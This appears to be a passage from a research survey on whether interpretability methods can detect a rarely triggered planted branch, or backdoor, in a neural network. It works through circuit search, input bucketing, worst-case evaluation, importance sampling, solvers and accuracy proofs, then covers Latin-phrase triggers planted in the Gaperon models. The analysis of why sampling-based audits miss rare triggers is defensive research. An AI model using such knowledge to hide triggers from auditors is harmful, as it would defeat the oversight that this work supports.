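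The researchers recommend repeating a search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This is sensible for common behaviour but would usually remove a rare branch. Suppose each run uses 100 inputs, the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 inputs on average, and the search keeps the branch whenever at least one of its inputs contains the trigger. Each run then has about a 10% chance of finding the branch, and the chance that at least two of three runs find it is about 2.5%.

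Testing each circuit on the other bands wouldn't necessarily reveal the branch either. The smallest difference in accuracy that the test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A branch that fires on 1 input in 1,000 can change average accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

The study also found that testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* kept all outgoing connections when it converted the InterpBench references, because the benchmark defines circuits by their components. This expanded one reference from 30 edges to 587 without changing its answers, but many of the edges that the researchers later swapped may have had little to do with the task.

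*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measured variation between samples more directly. It drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, ran a search on each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit).

A new search method, CEAP, gave overlaps at least as high as those of EAP-IG. But high overlap would not show that a search reliably finds a rare branch. If two circuits of 1,000 edges are identical except that one has the branch's five edges and the other has five different ones, their overlap is 995/1,005, or 99%.

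Rewording the prompts made a much larger difference. On a task where GPT-2 Small chooses a singular or plural verb, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges. The researchers conclude that different templates activate different circuits. This may not follow, because the copying results show that circuits with different edges can do the same thing. But if the conclusion is right, an unusual wording could trigger a rare branch, and a search that averages over all wordings might discard its circuit.

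### Testing a measurement on something known to be there

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends checking that a measurement can detect a known positive before treating a negative result as evidence. Its known positives are directions, or patterns of activation, that represent moral content in real language models. They are not planted, but the same reasoning applies to planted branches.

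In one case, the measurement was meant to show whether a direction belonged to a set of moral directions at the point where the model decides whether to refuse a request. Directions already known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. The measurement could not distinguish known moral content from random directions there, so a low score for another direction was not evidence that it was unrelated to morality.

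Another check required a set of components to account for at least 90% of a signal, so it accepted a result of 305% that came from leaving out a normalization step. Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with a check that also rejects results above 110%. An upper limit would also help with faithfulness, where the Edge Pruning circuit scored 1.486 but reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors. The evidence for these recommendations comes from a single research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models studied.

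We can check a search for a rare branch in the same way, by planting a branch with a similar trigger frequency and running the search with the same sample size and threshold. If the search misses the planted branch, its failure to find one in another network is very weak evidence that the network has none.

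## Small networks trained on tasks with branches

A researcher can also plant a branch by training a network on a task whose correct answer depends on a condition. To answer correctly, the network must respond to that condition, but the way it does so depends on training. Such a network is more natural than a compiled model or a network trained on swaps, but there is no reference circuit to compare a method's findings against.

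### A logic task with one branch

The best-studied example is the logic task from Li and colleagues, "(A and B) or C". Each input is a list of six tokens, t0 to t5, and the three statements compare pairs of them:

- o1: t2 and t4 are different
- o2: t0 and t5 are different
- o3: t1 and t3 are the same

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", which they call o5. The trigger is "o1 and o2", which they call o4. The model was trained on inputs and answers alone and reached 99.7% accuracy, but it could have learned an equivalent formula, such as "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

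They then dropped the formula and started from a high-level model with a single variable, o5. The only hypothesis in this model is that the network computes the answer somewhere and then outputs it. To find where, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction in a layer's activations rather than individual neurons. Gradient descent adjusts the direction until swapping the activations along it changes the output as the high-level model predicts.

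DAS found a nearly perfect match at the final token, where the network must have computed the answer. It also found a direction at an earlier token (position 77, layer 7) with an IIA of about 0.78. A swap that did nothing would score about 0.53, because two random inputs have the same answer that often. The earlier direction therefore carries some information relevant to the answer, but not all of it.

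### The score to expect when the branch is missing

The direction at position 77 appears to track only o3. To calculate what such a direction should score, let q be the share of inputs on which o4 is true, and suppose o3 is true half the time, independently of o4.

After the swap, the high-level model outputs the source's answer, "o4 of the source, or o3 of the source". The network has received only the source's o3, so it outputs "o4 of the base, or o3 of the source". If the source's o3 is true, both outputs are true. If it is false, the outputs differ whenever base and source have different values of o4, which happens for 2q(1 − q) of pairs. Since o3 is false half the time, the two disagree on q(1 − q) of all pairs, and

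IIA = 1 − q(1 − q).

When o1 and o2 are each true half the time, q is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The table shows the effect of making the branch rarer. Its last column, also calculated, is the share of pairs on which the swap works in both directions, which matters for the next method.

| q | IIA without the branch | Pairs that agree in both directions |
|---|---|---|
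| 0.25 | 0.81 | 71.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 86.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 99.85% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 99.985% |

The "or" in the formula also makes the branch harder for circuit discovery to find. When o4 and o3 are both true, changing either one to false leaves the answer true, so neither seems to matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that searches which corrupt parts of a normal run can't recover every input to an "or", and notes that most current methods work this way. Searches that start from a corrupted run and restore parts of it can recover every input to an "or", but not every input to an "and". The logic task contains both operations, so a researcher would need both kinds of search.

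### Sorting inputs into buckets

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that the high-level model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. To find out which, Li and colleagues tried the swap in both directions on every pair of inputs in a sample. They drew the results as an interchangeability graph, where each input is a point and a line joins two inputs if the swap works both ways. If every pair in a set is joined, the high-level model is perfect on that set.

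Finding the largest such set is too slow for all but small graphs, so they used a greedy search. They ran it from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly adding whichever input kept the set most densely connected, until any further addition would have left fewer than 98% of the pairs joined. They called the largest resulting set the target bucket.

In the logic task, o4 was false on most inputs in the target bucket. On these inputs the answer is the same as o3, so a direction that carries only o3 is enough to match the high-level model. On most of the remaining inputs, o4 was true. The answer is then always true, so swapping o3 between these inputs makes no difference. The failures come from swaps between the two groups.

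Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which bucket a new input belongs in. One used the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Both predicted the buckets well and mostly agreed with each other, so the division was not an accident of the sampled inputs.

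### Recovering the missing variable

The buckets differ in o4, which the first high-level model lacked, so Li and colleagues made o4 a variable and ran DAS again. They found a nearly perfect match at position 81 in layer 7 and a weaker one at position 78 in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs for the weaker match, o1 was always false in the target bucket, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. In two rounds, they went from a high-level model containing only the answer to one containing the full formula.

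The paper concludes that the network uses "(o1 and o2) or o3" rather than the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". The strong match for o4 supports this, but the paper reports searches only for o1 to o4. Searching for "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3" would have tested the alternative directly.

The method succeeded in finding an unmodelled branch, since it singled out the triggered inputs without being told the trigger. However, a person still had to look at the buckets and recognise o4 as the difference between them, which was easy with three true-or-false statements and a branch that fires on a quarter of inputs.

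### The same method on larger models

Li and colleagues also tried the method on two tasks that nobody had designed to include a branch. In the first, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question like "Who filled a cup?" In the high-level model, the network looks up the answer by the position of the sentence. Researchers had already found by hand that this description holds near the start and end of the list but not in the middle.

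Only 24% of pairs in the graph were joined. The target bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one, which matches the earlier finding. A rule based on these positions selected new inputs with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, so sentence position explains most, but not all, of the difference between the buckets.

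The second task was to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about the city, such as its country and time zone, in Llama-3.1-8B. A version of DAS found a subspace with an IIA of only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were joined. The method found two dense groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap can pass without having any effect. If both cities are English-speaking, for example, the high-level model predicts that the swap will change nothing. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general. A bucket containing only triggered inputs could get a high score for the same reason, if the branch gives them all the same output.

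In both tasks, the high-level model failed on a large share of inputs, so neither result shows that the method would find a failure that occurs on one input in 1,000.

### How bucketing would lose a rare branch

Li and colleagues recommend bucketing when IIA is intermediate, and say that a nearly perfect score may mean the high-level model is already adequate. With q at 0.0001, the o3 direction would score 0.9999, so a researcher following this advice might never start bucketing.

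Before the search begins, Li and colleagues discard every input that the network gets wrong, so that they don't mistake the network's errors for faults in the explanation. In the logic task, the branch is part of the correct answer, so most triggered inputs are kept. But planted misbehaviour usually counts as an error on the task. In the digit-sum example, this step would remove every triggered input.

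The discarded inputs would then be a good place to look for the trigger. Suppose a network makes ordinary errors on 0.3% of inputs, as in the logic task, and a planted branch causes errors on another 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 30 of the discarded inputs would contain the trigger.

If the triggered inputs survive, the 98% tolerance can still hide them. Suppose a share q of the inputs contain the trigger, and every swap between a triggered and an ordinary input fails in at least one direction. Then the share of pairs that are not joined is 2q(1 − q), which is below 2% when q is below about 1%, so the search can put every input into the target bucket. In the logic task the limit on q is slightly higher, about 1.35%, because some swaps between the two groups still work.

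In the sentence task, the graph had 512 inputs, which form 130,816 pairs. Five triggered inputs would spoil at most 2,535 pairs, or 1.94%, so the search could tolerate all five. If the trigger occurred in 1 in 10,000 inputs, the 512 would probably include none with the trigger.

Requiring every pair to be joined would separate the triggered inputs in an ideal network, but in a trained one, a few unrelated failures can break up a large set that is otherwise consistent, so Li and colleagues allow some tolerance. The classifier could still miss the triggered inputs. If 5 of 512 inputs were in a separate bucket, a classifier that always predicted the larger bucket would be right 99% of the time.

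### Combining several high-level models

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* takes a similar approach but keeps several explanations at once. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, high-level models that first add two of the numbers each fitted part of the time, and the one that adds X and Y first fitted best.

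They therefore allow different explanations for different inputs. For example, a combined model might represent the network as having already added X and Y on some inputs but still holding the three numbers separately on others. This makes combined models a natural way to describe a branch.

There is always a safe but useless explanation. The trivial model has one variable, which holds the final answer, and makes no claim about how the network got there. The researchers define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model. Faithfulness here means IIA. A model can always gain faithfulness by giving up strength, so the aim is to explain as many inputs as possible at a chosen level of faithfulness. They assign the inputs as follows:

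1. For each candidate model, try every pair of inputs in both directions, and score the pair 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how many of the two swaps agree.
2. Sort the inputs by how well they connect to the others, then add them one at a time while the average score stays at or above the chosen level.
3. Give the largest resulting set to its model, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
4. Leave any inputs that remain to the trivial model.

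In tests of layer 7 on all 1,000 possible inputs to the addition task, combined models explained more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1. There was little difference at 0.8.

The second task, evaluating logical expressions with optional negations such as "not (X and not Y)", had only 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, the single models in one comparison explained at most 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while combinations of them explained 75%. In another comparison, a combination explained 88%. At a faithfulness of 0.8, every model, single or combined, explained all the inputs.

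That last result shows that a threshold of 0.8 is lenient. In the logic task, a direction that carries only o3 has an expected IIA of 0.81, so it would pass when tested across all inputs even though it misses a branch that fires on a quarter of them.

If the researchers require perfect faithfulness, they can't use a model that lacks the branch for triggered inputs. They have to assign those inputs to the trivial model, which lowers strength by p, the trigger frequency. For the digit-sum network, faithfulness would be 100% and strength 99.99%. The trivial model must copy the network's actual answer here, because the network doesn't output the correct sum on triggered inputs. At a required faithfulness of 0.95, omitting the branch may not lower strength. By the same calculation as for the buckets, the method could omit any branch with a trigger frequency below about 2.6% without lowering strength.

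Still, the approach improves on a single average by listing the inputs it could not explain. When researchers have tried every possible input, that list includes all the ones that trigger the branch. But the list is long in practice. Even the best combination quoted above left about 12% of the inputs unexplained, and a rare branch would account for very few of them.

### Different explanations that all fit

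Méloux and colleagues studied explanations that are right on all inputs, unlike the incomplete ones described so far. In the network described earlier that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. The two candidate algorithms they tried fitted perfectly at 159 places in total.

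These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. For another network, they tried all 56 formulas for exclusive-or up to a certain complexity, and four fitted. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation. Other differences are more substantial, such as which of two neurons carries "at least one".

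Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The result for a language model is therefore hard to predict, because it is much larger but also performs far more tasks.

In one experiment, they trained 100 networks on data in which some of the four possible inputs were more common than others. Networks trained on more uneven data tended to have a larger number of perfect circuits, about 326 more for each bit of entropy the data lost. The exact figure means little, because the fitted line predicts a negative number of circuits when all inputs are equally common. But the direction suggests that a branch trained on few examples might have a less clearly defined circuit.

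In the logic task, for example, "(o1 and o2) or o3" has an obvious branch, while "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" gives the same answers but doesn't compute "o1 and o2" as a separate step. If both formulas fitted the network, we couldn't fault an explanation based on the second for leaving out o4.

Networks trained on the same task can also differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries this information, which they defined as a set whose values can be swapped with the right result more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An experimenter who trains several networks with the same branch therefore can't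 use the circuit from one to judge what a method finds in another.

### Finding a branch that the network does not use

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a match between a network and a high-level model always exists if the match can be any non-linear function. It also shows that researchers can learn such matches even for networks that don't solve the task. Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only simple matches, such as the single directions that DAS finds.

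*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap working as predicted is not always enough to establish how the network computes its output. Suppose the activations differ along one direction between two kinds of input, but this difference does not affect the output in question, while a separate direction does. A search can combine the two directions into a swap that measures the difference along the first and shifts the activations along the second. The swap then works as predicted, although the network itself never connects the two directions.

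Sutter and colleagues' most relevant example is carrying in two-digit addition. This is a branch in the ordinary sense, because the network should add 1 to the tens if the last digits add up to 10 or more. With random last digits, this happens 45% of the time. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Previous attempts to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary DAS had failed, but a slightly more flexible search by Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace where such swaps often worked.

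They then removed the subspace. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and about the same with random subspaces removed. If the model had depended on this subspace to carry, it should have got many of the sums with a carry wrong. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not depend on it. They also found that the same kind of search could make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which does not happen in ordinary addition.

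For a rare branch, the researcher would have to measure the effect of the removal on triggered inputs alone, since average accuracy would barely change whether or not the removal disabled the branch.

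## Tests that look for the worst inputs instead of the average

Researchers can judge an explanation by how badly it does on its worst inputs instead of by its average over all inputs, so that one bad failure counts however rare it is. They still have to find the inputs where the explanation fails or prove that there are none.

### Scoring a circuit by its worst inputs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three circuits published by other researchers. The first handles sentences like the one about Mary and John. The second, the "greater-than" circuit, completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

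For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, and paired every ordinary prompt with every replacement, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the replacement prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
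|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit is the most robust. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top choice of year matches the model's. The divergence is highest when the ordinary prompt has a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement prompt has 01, which leaves nearly all of them.

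The Mary and John circuit did worst on prompts about romantic objects, especially "kiss" and "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in normal contexts and become active when such an object appears. That would be an unplanted branch, but not a rarely triggered one in this test, because the prompts use only eight objects and "kiss" and "necklace" should appear in about a quarter of them. Romantic objects also don't account for all the worst results, since four of the ten worst pairs are about a basketball.

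The million pairs contain only 1,000 different ordinary prompts. If the trigger occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains it. A triggered replacement would also expose the branch, because the components outside the circuit would carry the trigger signal into every ordinary prompt. But if the replacements contain the trigger equally often, there is still an 82% chance that it appears in neither the ordinary prompts nor the replacements.

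The researchers could do much better by drawing a new prompt and replacement for every pair, because about 100 of the million prompts would then contain the trigger. This would take roughly three times as many runs, since the model must also process each new prompt and replacement in full.

### Whether the ablation causes the extremes

A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is missing something. The pair with a divergence of 14.64 has the ordinary prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". In the replacement prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, so "them" is a natural ending. The resampled components may have carried that answer over, which would be the context distortion described earlier.

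Other results support this. The same replacement appears in five of the ten worst Mary and John pairs. For the Python task, a single replacement appears in seven of the ten worst pairs. It has a parameter called "file", which the circuit often predicts even though the ordinary prompt doesn't contain it.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also ran a milder test, in which the replacement had the same place and object as the ordinary prompt and only the names differed. For the Mary and John circuit, the mean divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 and the maximum from 14.64 to 8.83. The mismatched replacements therefore caused most of the average divergence, but a much smaller part of the extreme.

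The remaining failures are harder to attribute to the replacement. In all ten bad pairs the researchers list for this test, the circuit outputs the name of the person giving the object, and seven of the ten pairs are about a kiss or a necklace. The replacement always has the same object, so mismatched objects can't be the cause. The circuit may well be missing something, though resampling the names could still be part of the problem.

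The choice of replacement also affects whether a planted branch would stand out. Suppose leaving out the branch causes a divergence of 8. With mismatched replacements, about 5% of ordinary Mary and John pairs diverge at least that much, so the researcher would have 50,000 other failures to look through. Matched replacements reduce that share to fewer than 1 in 10,000.

A planted model would help separate the two explanations. If a researcher ran this test on a circuit already known to be complete, any extreme divergence would have to come from the ablation. The researcher would then know how large a divergence to expect when nothing is missing from the circuit.

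### How many inputs a percentile needs

The maximum in a sample can depend on a single odd input, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how to put an upper limit on a percentile. To limit the 99th percentile, the researcher draws n independent scores, ranks them from lowest to highest, and picks the one at rank k, a little above the 99th percentile of the sample. The true 99th percentile is no higher than this score with probability

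P(B ≤ k − 1), where B follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 0.99.

B is the number of scores from the lowest 99% of the distribution. The limit fails only if B is so large that the score at rank k is one of those scores.

In one row of their table, the researchers set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of the sampled scores and require 95% confidence. This takes 1,049 scores, so the limit is the sixth highest. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound mentioned earlier, would require 59,915 scores for the same guarantee.

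This takes little computation, but it doesn't help with our branch. The 99th percentile ignores the worst 1% of inputs, and a 1-in-10,000 trigger affects only a hundredth of that share. Covering the trigger would require a limit on the 99.99th percentile. Even if the highest score in the sample is used as that limit, 95% confidence requires about 30,000 independent inputs, the same number needed for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. The million pairs don't count as a million independent inputs, because they reuse the same prompts. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000, which they say is conservative.

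### Searching for a rare output

Importance sampling can find a rare event without waiting for it to turn up by chance. The researcher draws inputs from a biased distribution in which the rare event is more common, then gives each input a weight to correct for the bias:

weight = (probability under the original distribution) / (probability under the biased one).

The average of the weights, counting zero for every input without the event, is an unbiased estimate of how often the event really occurs.

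Suppose the digit-sum network's trigger were seven digits long instead of four, so that p is 1 in 10 million. If the researcher makes the correct digit come up half the time in each of the seven places, 1 input in 128 contains the trigger. Each input that contains it has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁷, or 0.0000128, and dividing this by 128 gives the original p of 1 in 10 million. A thousand biased inputs would contain about eight triggers, while a thousand random ones would almost certainly contain none.

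Here the researcher already knew which digits to favour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways of finding a useful bias automatically. Both start from an output token chosen in advance:

- The independent-token method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible input token raises the score of the chosen output. It makes the helpful tokens more common at each position, then repeats the process.
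- The Metropolis–Hastings method takes a random walk through the inputs. It changes one token at a time and favours inputs that give the chosen output a high score, so it can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

Two other tested methods never look for an input that produces the chosen token. The better one takes the activations just before the output for n random inputs and splits each into two parts. It combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

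Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. They ran about 4.3 billion examples of each kind through each model to learn the true probabilities. For each model and kind of input, they then chose 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could make only 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to be useful. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The independent-token method did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones.

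Importance sampling would find a planted branch if each correct digit of the trigger slightly raised the score of the branch's output, because the gradients would then lead the search to the full trigger. But if the trigger signal stays at exactly zero until all seven digits are right, the gradients contain no information about the trigger, and the search would do little better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour.

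An extreme case is a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would not find such an input, but we can easily estimate the probability of any particular output by treating the function as random.

The researcher also has to specify which output to look for. The branch in the digit-sum network only adds 1, so the network outputs one of the same ten digits whether or not the branch is triggered. One solution is to treat the network and the proposed explanation as a single system and search for inputs on which their answers differ. Wu and Hilton define the problem broadly enough to allow something like this, but their experiments covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another.

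None of this is necessary for our original trigger. It occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs, so a budget of 65,536 random inputs would include about six or seven triggers. Importance sampling is worth using only for rarer branches.

### A later test with different results

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs but got less encouraging results for importance sampling. For the rarest outputs, both versions of it often found no input that produced them, so they estimated zero. The recombination method never estimated zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest outputs.

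Wu and Hilton had used the known true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because their score was undefined for an estimate of zero. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a score that can handle zeros and fixed a bug in the code for the recombination method. The recombination method then beat both kinds of importance sampling on hexadecimal strings in all three models. We can't tell how much of the change comes from the new score and how much from the bug fix.

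They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the chosen token. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, changes the copies at random without letting any drop below the cutoff for that round, and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept, so reaching 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The new method was usually closer to the truth than recombination when over- and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

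Neither of these methods needs to find a triggering input, which helps when the search is hard. But both extrapolate from a sample of ordinary activations, so they are a poor fit for a branch that is completely off on ordinary inputs. If the trigger signal is zero throughout the sample, the sample contains no information about what happens when the signal comes on. Even if the staged method did reach an activation that produces the output, there might be no text that leads to that activation, as Parulekar and Liu point out. They have no results for models with more than four layers, and they say the estimates are not a safety certificate.

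Researchers have tried related methods on larger models, but to find rare outputs rather than rare inputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fix the prompt and search the outputs a model could generate from it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, likewise concentrate on partly written outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. If a branch runs only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, generating more outputs from a prompt without that phrase is unlikely to help.

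### Trying every input

The most reliable way to find a rare branch is to run the network on every possible input and compare each output with the one the explanation predicts. This reveals any disagreement, however rarely the branch triggers.

The time needed to try every input grows very quickly with input length. The digit-sum network takes twenty digits, so it has 10²⁰ possible inputs, which would take about 3 billion years to run at 1,000 a second. The models in Wu and Hilton's tests have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. That allows about 2.3 billion two-token inputs, fewer than the researchers ran for a single kind of input. There are about 112 trillion three-token inputs, more than 1,000 times as many as they ran in total to learn the true probabilities.

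An experimenter planting a branch can avoid the problem by choosing a task small enough to test every input, such as the compiled addition task with its million possible sums. For larger tasks, the experimenter can instead reason about many inputs at once.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A solver is software that either proves a precise claim or returns a case where it fails. Somani (2026) used one in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* to check explanations of circuits. In one test, a short program matched the output of a quotation-mark circuit on all the examples used to choose the program. The solver compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit and returned an input on which the program and the circuit differed. Given an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark, the circuit produced a single quote and the program produced a double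 quote.

We would want this kind of result for a planted branch, because a solver doesn't depend on the trigger appearing in a sample. But the solver needs a mathematical description of the whole computation.

Somani first did this for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks: closing a quotation and closing a bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver proved four properties of each circuit:

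- It gives the same answer as a simple reference program on every input.
- Details that shouldn't matter to the task don't change the answer.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one input.
- Small changes to the circuit's final activations don't change the answer.

With so few inputs, trying them all is enough to establish agreement with the program. The solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

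When Somani retrained the model, the check of this last property returned "unknown" for both tasks. The model used a normalization layer that applies different formulas in different regions, and the method could prove the property only when the change stayed within one region. On 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, even a change of 0.001 might cross into another region. The solver found no wrong answers, so "unknown" meant only that the proof was incomplete. A version of the model without normalization passed the check.

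Encoding the original attention heads directly was intractable at the scale of GPT-2 Small, so Somani modified the model, removing its normalization layers and replacing selected attention heads with short programs. The solver then proved all four properties for a quotation circuit with three connections, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The check took 67 seconds. An earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so the whole list would have taken about a week.

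These proofs could all hold for a model with a planted branch. If the branch fires on none of the 1,280 prompts, the proofs don't cover it. Even if it fires on one, the solver compares the circuit with the reference program, and both could leave out the branch. The comparison also covers only which of the two quotation marks scores higher, so it would miss a branch that makes the model output something else. To find the branch, the researcher would have to encode the whole network, include triggered inputs in the claim, and check every output the branch might change. This might be possible for a very small model with a planted branch, but Somani did not do it for GPT-2.

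Somani also tried to find circuits in the GPT-2-sized model without replacing any heads, testing each on new prompts. The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. The second, selected on 512 prompts, failed on 1 of 256 new ones. The third, selected on 768 prompts, passed all 512 new ones but kept all 144 attention heads. The quotation circuit from the third attempt had only 17 connections and failed on 1 of 512 new prompts. It isn't clear whether such failures come from a missing mechanism or from small errors in a circuit with so few connections.

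### Proving a bound from the weights

Researchers can try to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs, instead of asking whether an explanation is exactly right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points.

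Running the network on every input is a proof, but a very long one. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works, for example to show that a group of inputs must all give the right answer. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

A valid proof of a network's accuracy must account for a planted branch, even if the person writing it doesn't know the trigger. If the branch makes the network wrong on a share p of inputs, nobody can prove an accuracy above 1 − p. A proof of 100% accuracy would therefore rule out any branch that causes errors.

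A proof that guarantees less than 100% accuracy can't rule out a planted branch. If the best proof guarantees 95%, the other 5% could be due to a planted branch or to a loose proof, and a branch that fires on 1 input in 10,000 would account for only 1/500 of that gap.

The gap also makes the method hard to scale. An explanation of a trained network never accounts for its weights exactly, and the remaining differences often have no pattern that a proof could use. The proof must assume the worst about each difference, although in practice they may largely cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as a key obstacle to short proofs. A rare branch that the explanation leaves out would be among these differences, so the researcher would see a weaker bound without necessarily knowing why.

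## Language models with a planted trigger

Language models with a planted trigger have no reference circuit. Researchers use them either to locate the mechanism, by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, or to find the trigger itself, as an auditor would have to do with somebody else's model. Success at locating the mechanism is weak evidence that a method can find the trigger, because an analyst who can write triggered prompts can activate the branch at will, so it is no longer rare.

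### A Latin phrase that switches the language

The Gaperon models, released in 2025, are English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Random text would almost never contain either phrase, whereas a few hundred random sums are enough to set off the hand-written addition backdoor.

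In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to the triggers. They took the openings of 1,000 English passages and added either a real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They ran the model with a fake phrase, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Every comparison therefore involves the trigger, even if it is rare in ordinary text.

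They repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing English passages with French or German ones, to find the heads that carry the language of ordinary text. The ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary language had three to six heads in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the model and language. The 8B model has about 1,000 heads, so two random sets of ten would usually share none.

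Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It made no significant difference to French in the two larger models, so the evidence that the shared heads matter is weaker for French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models, which were trained on a great deal of it.

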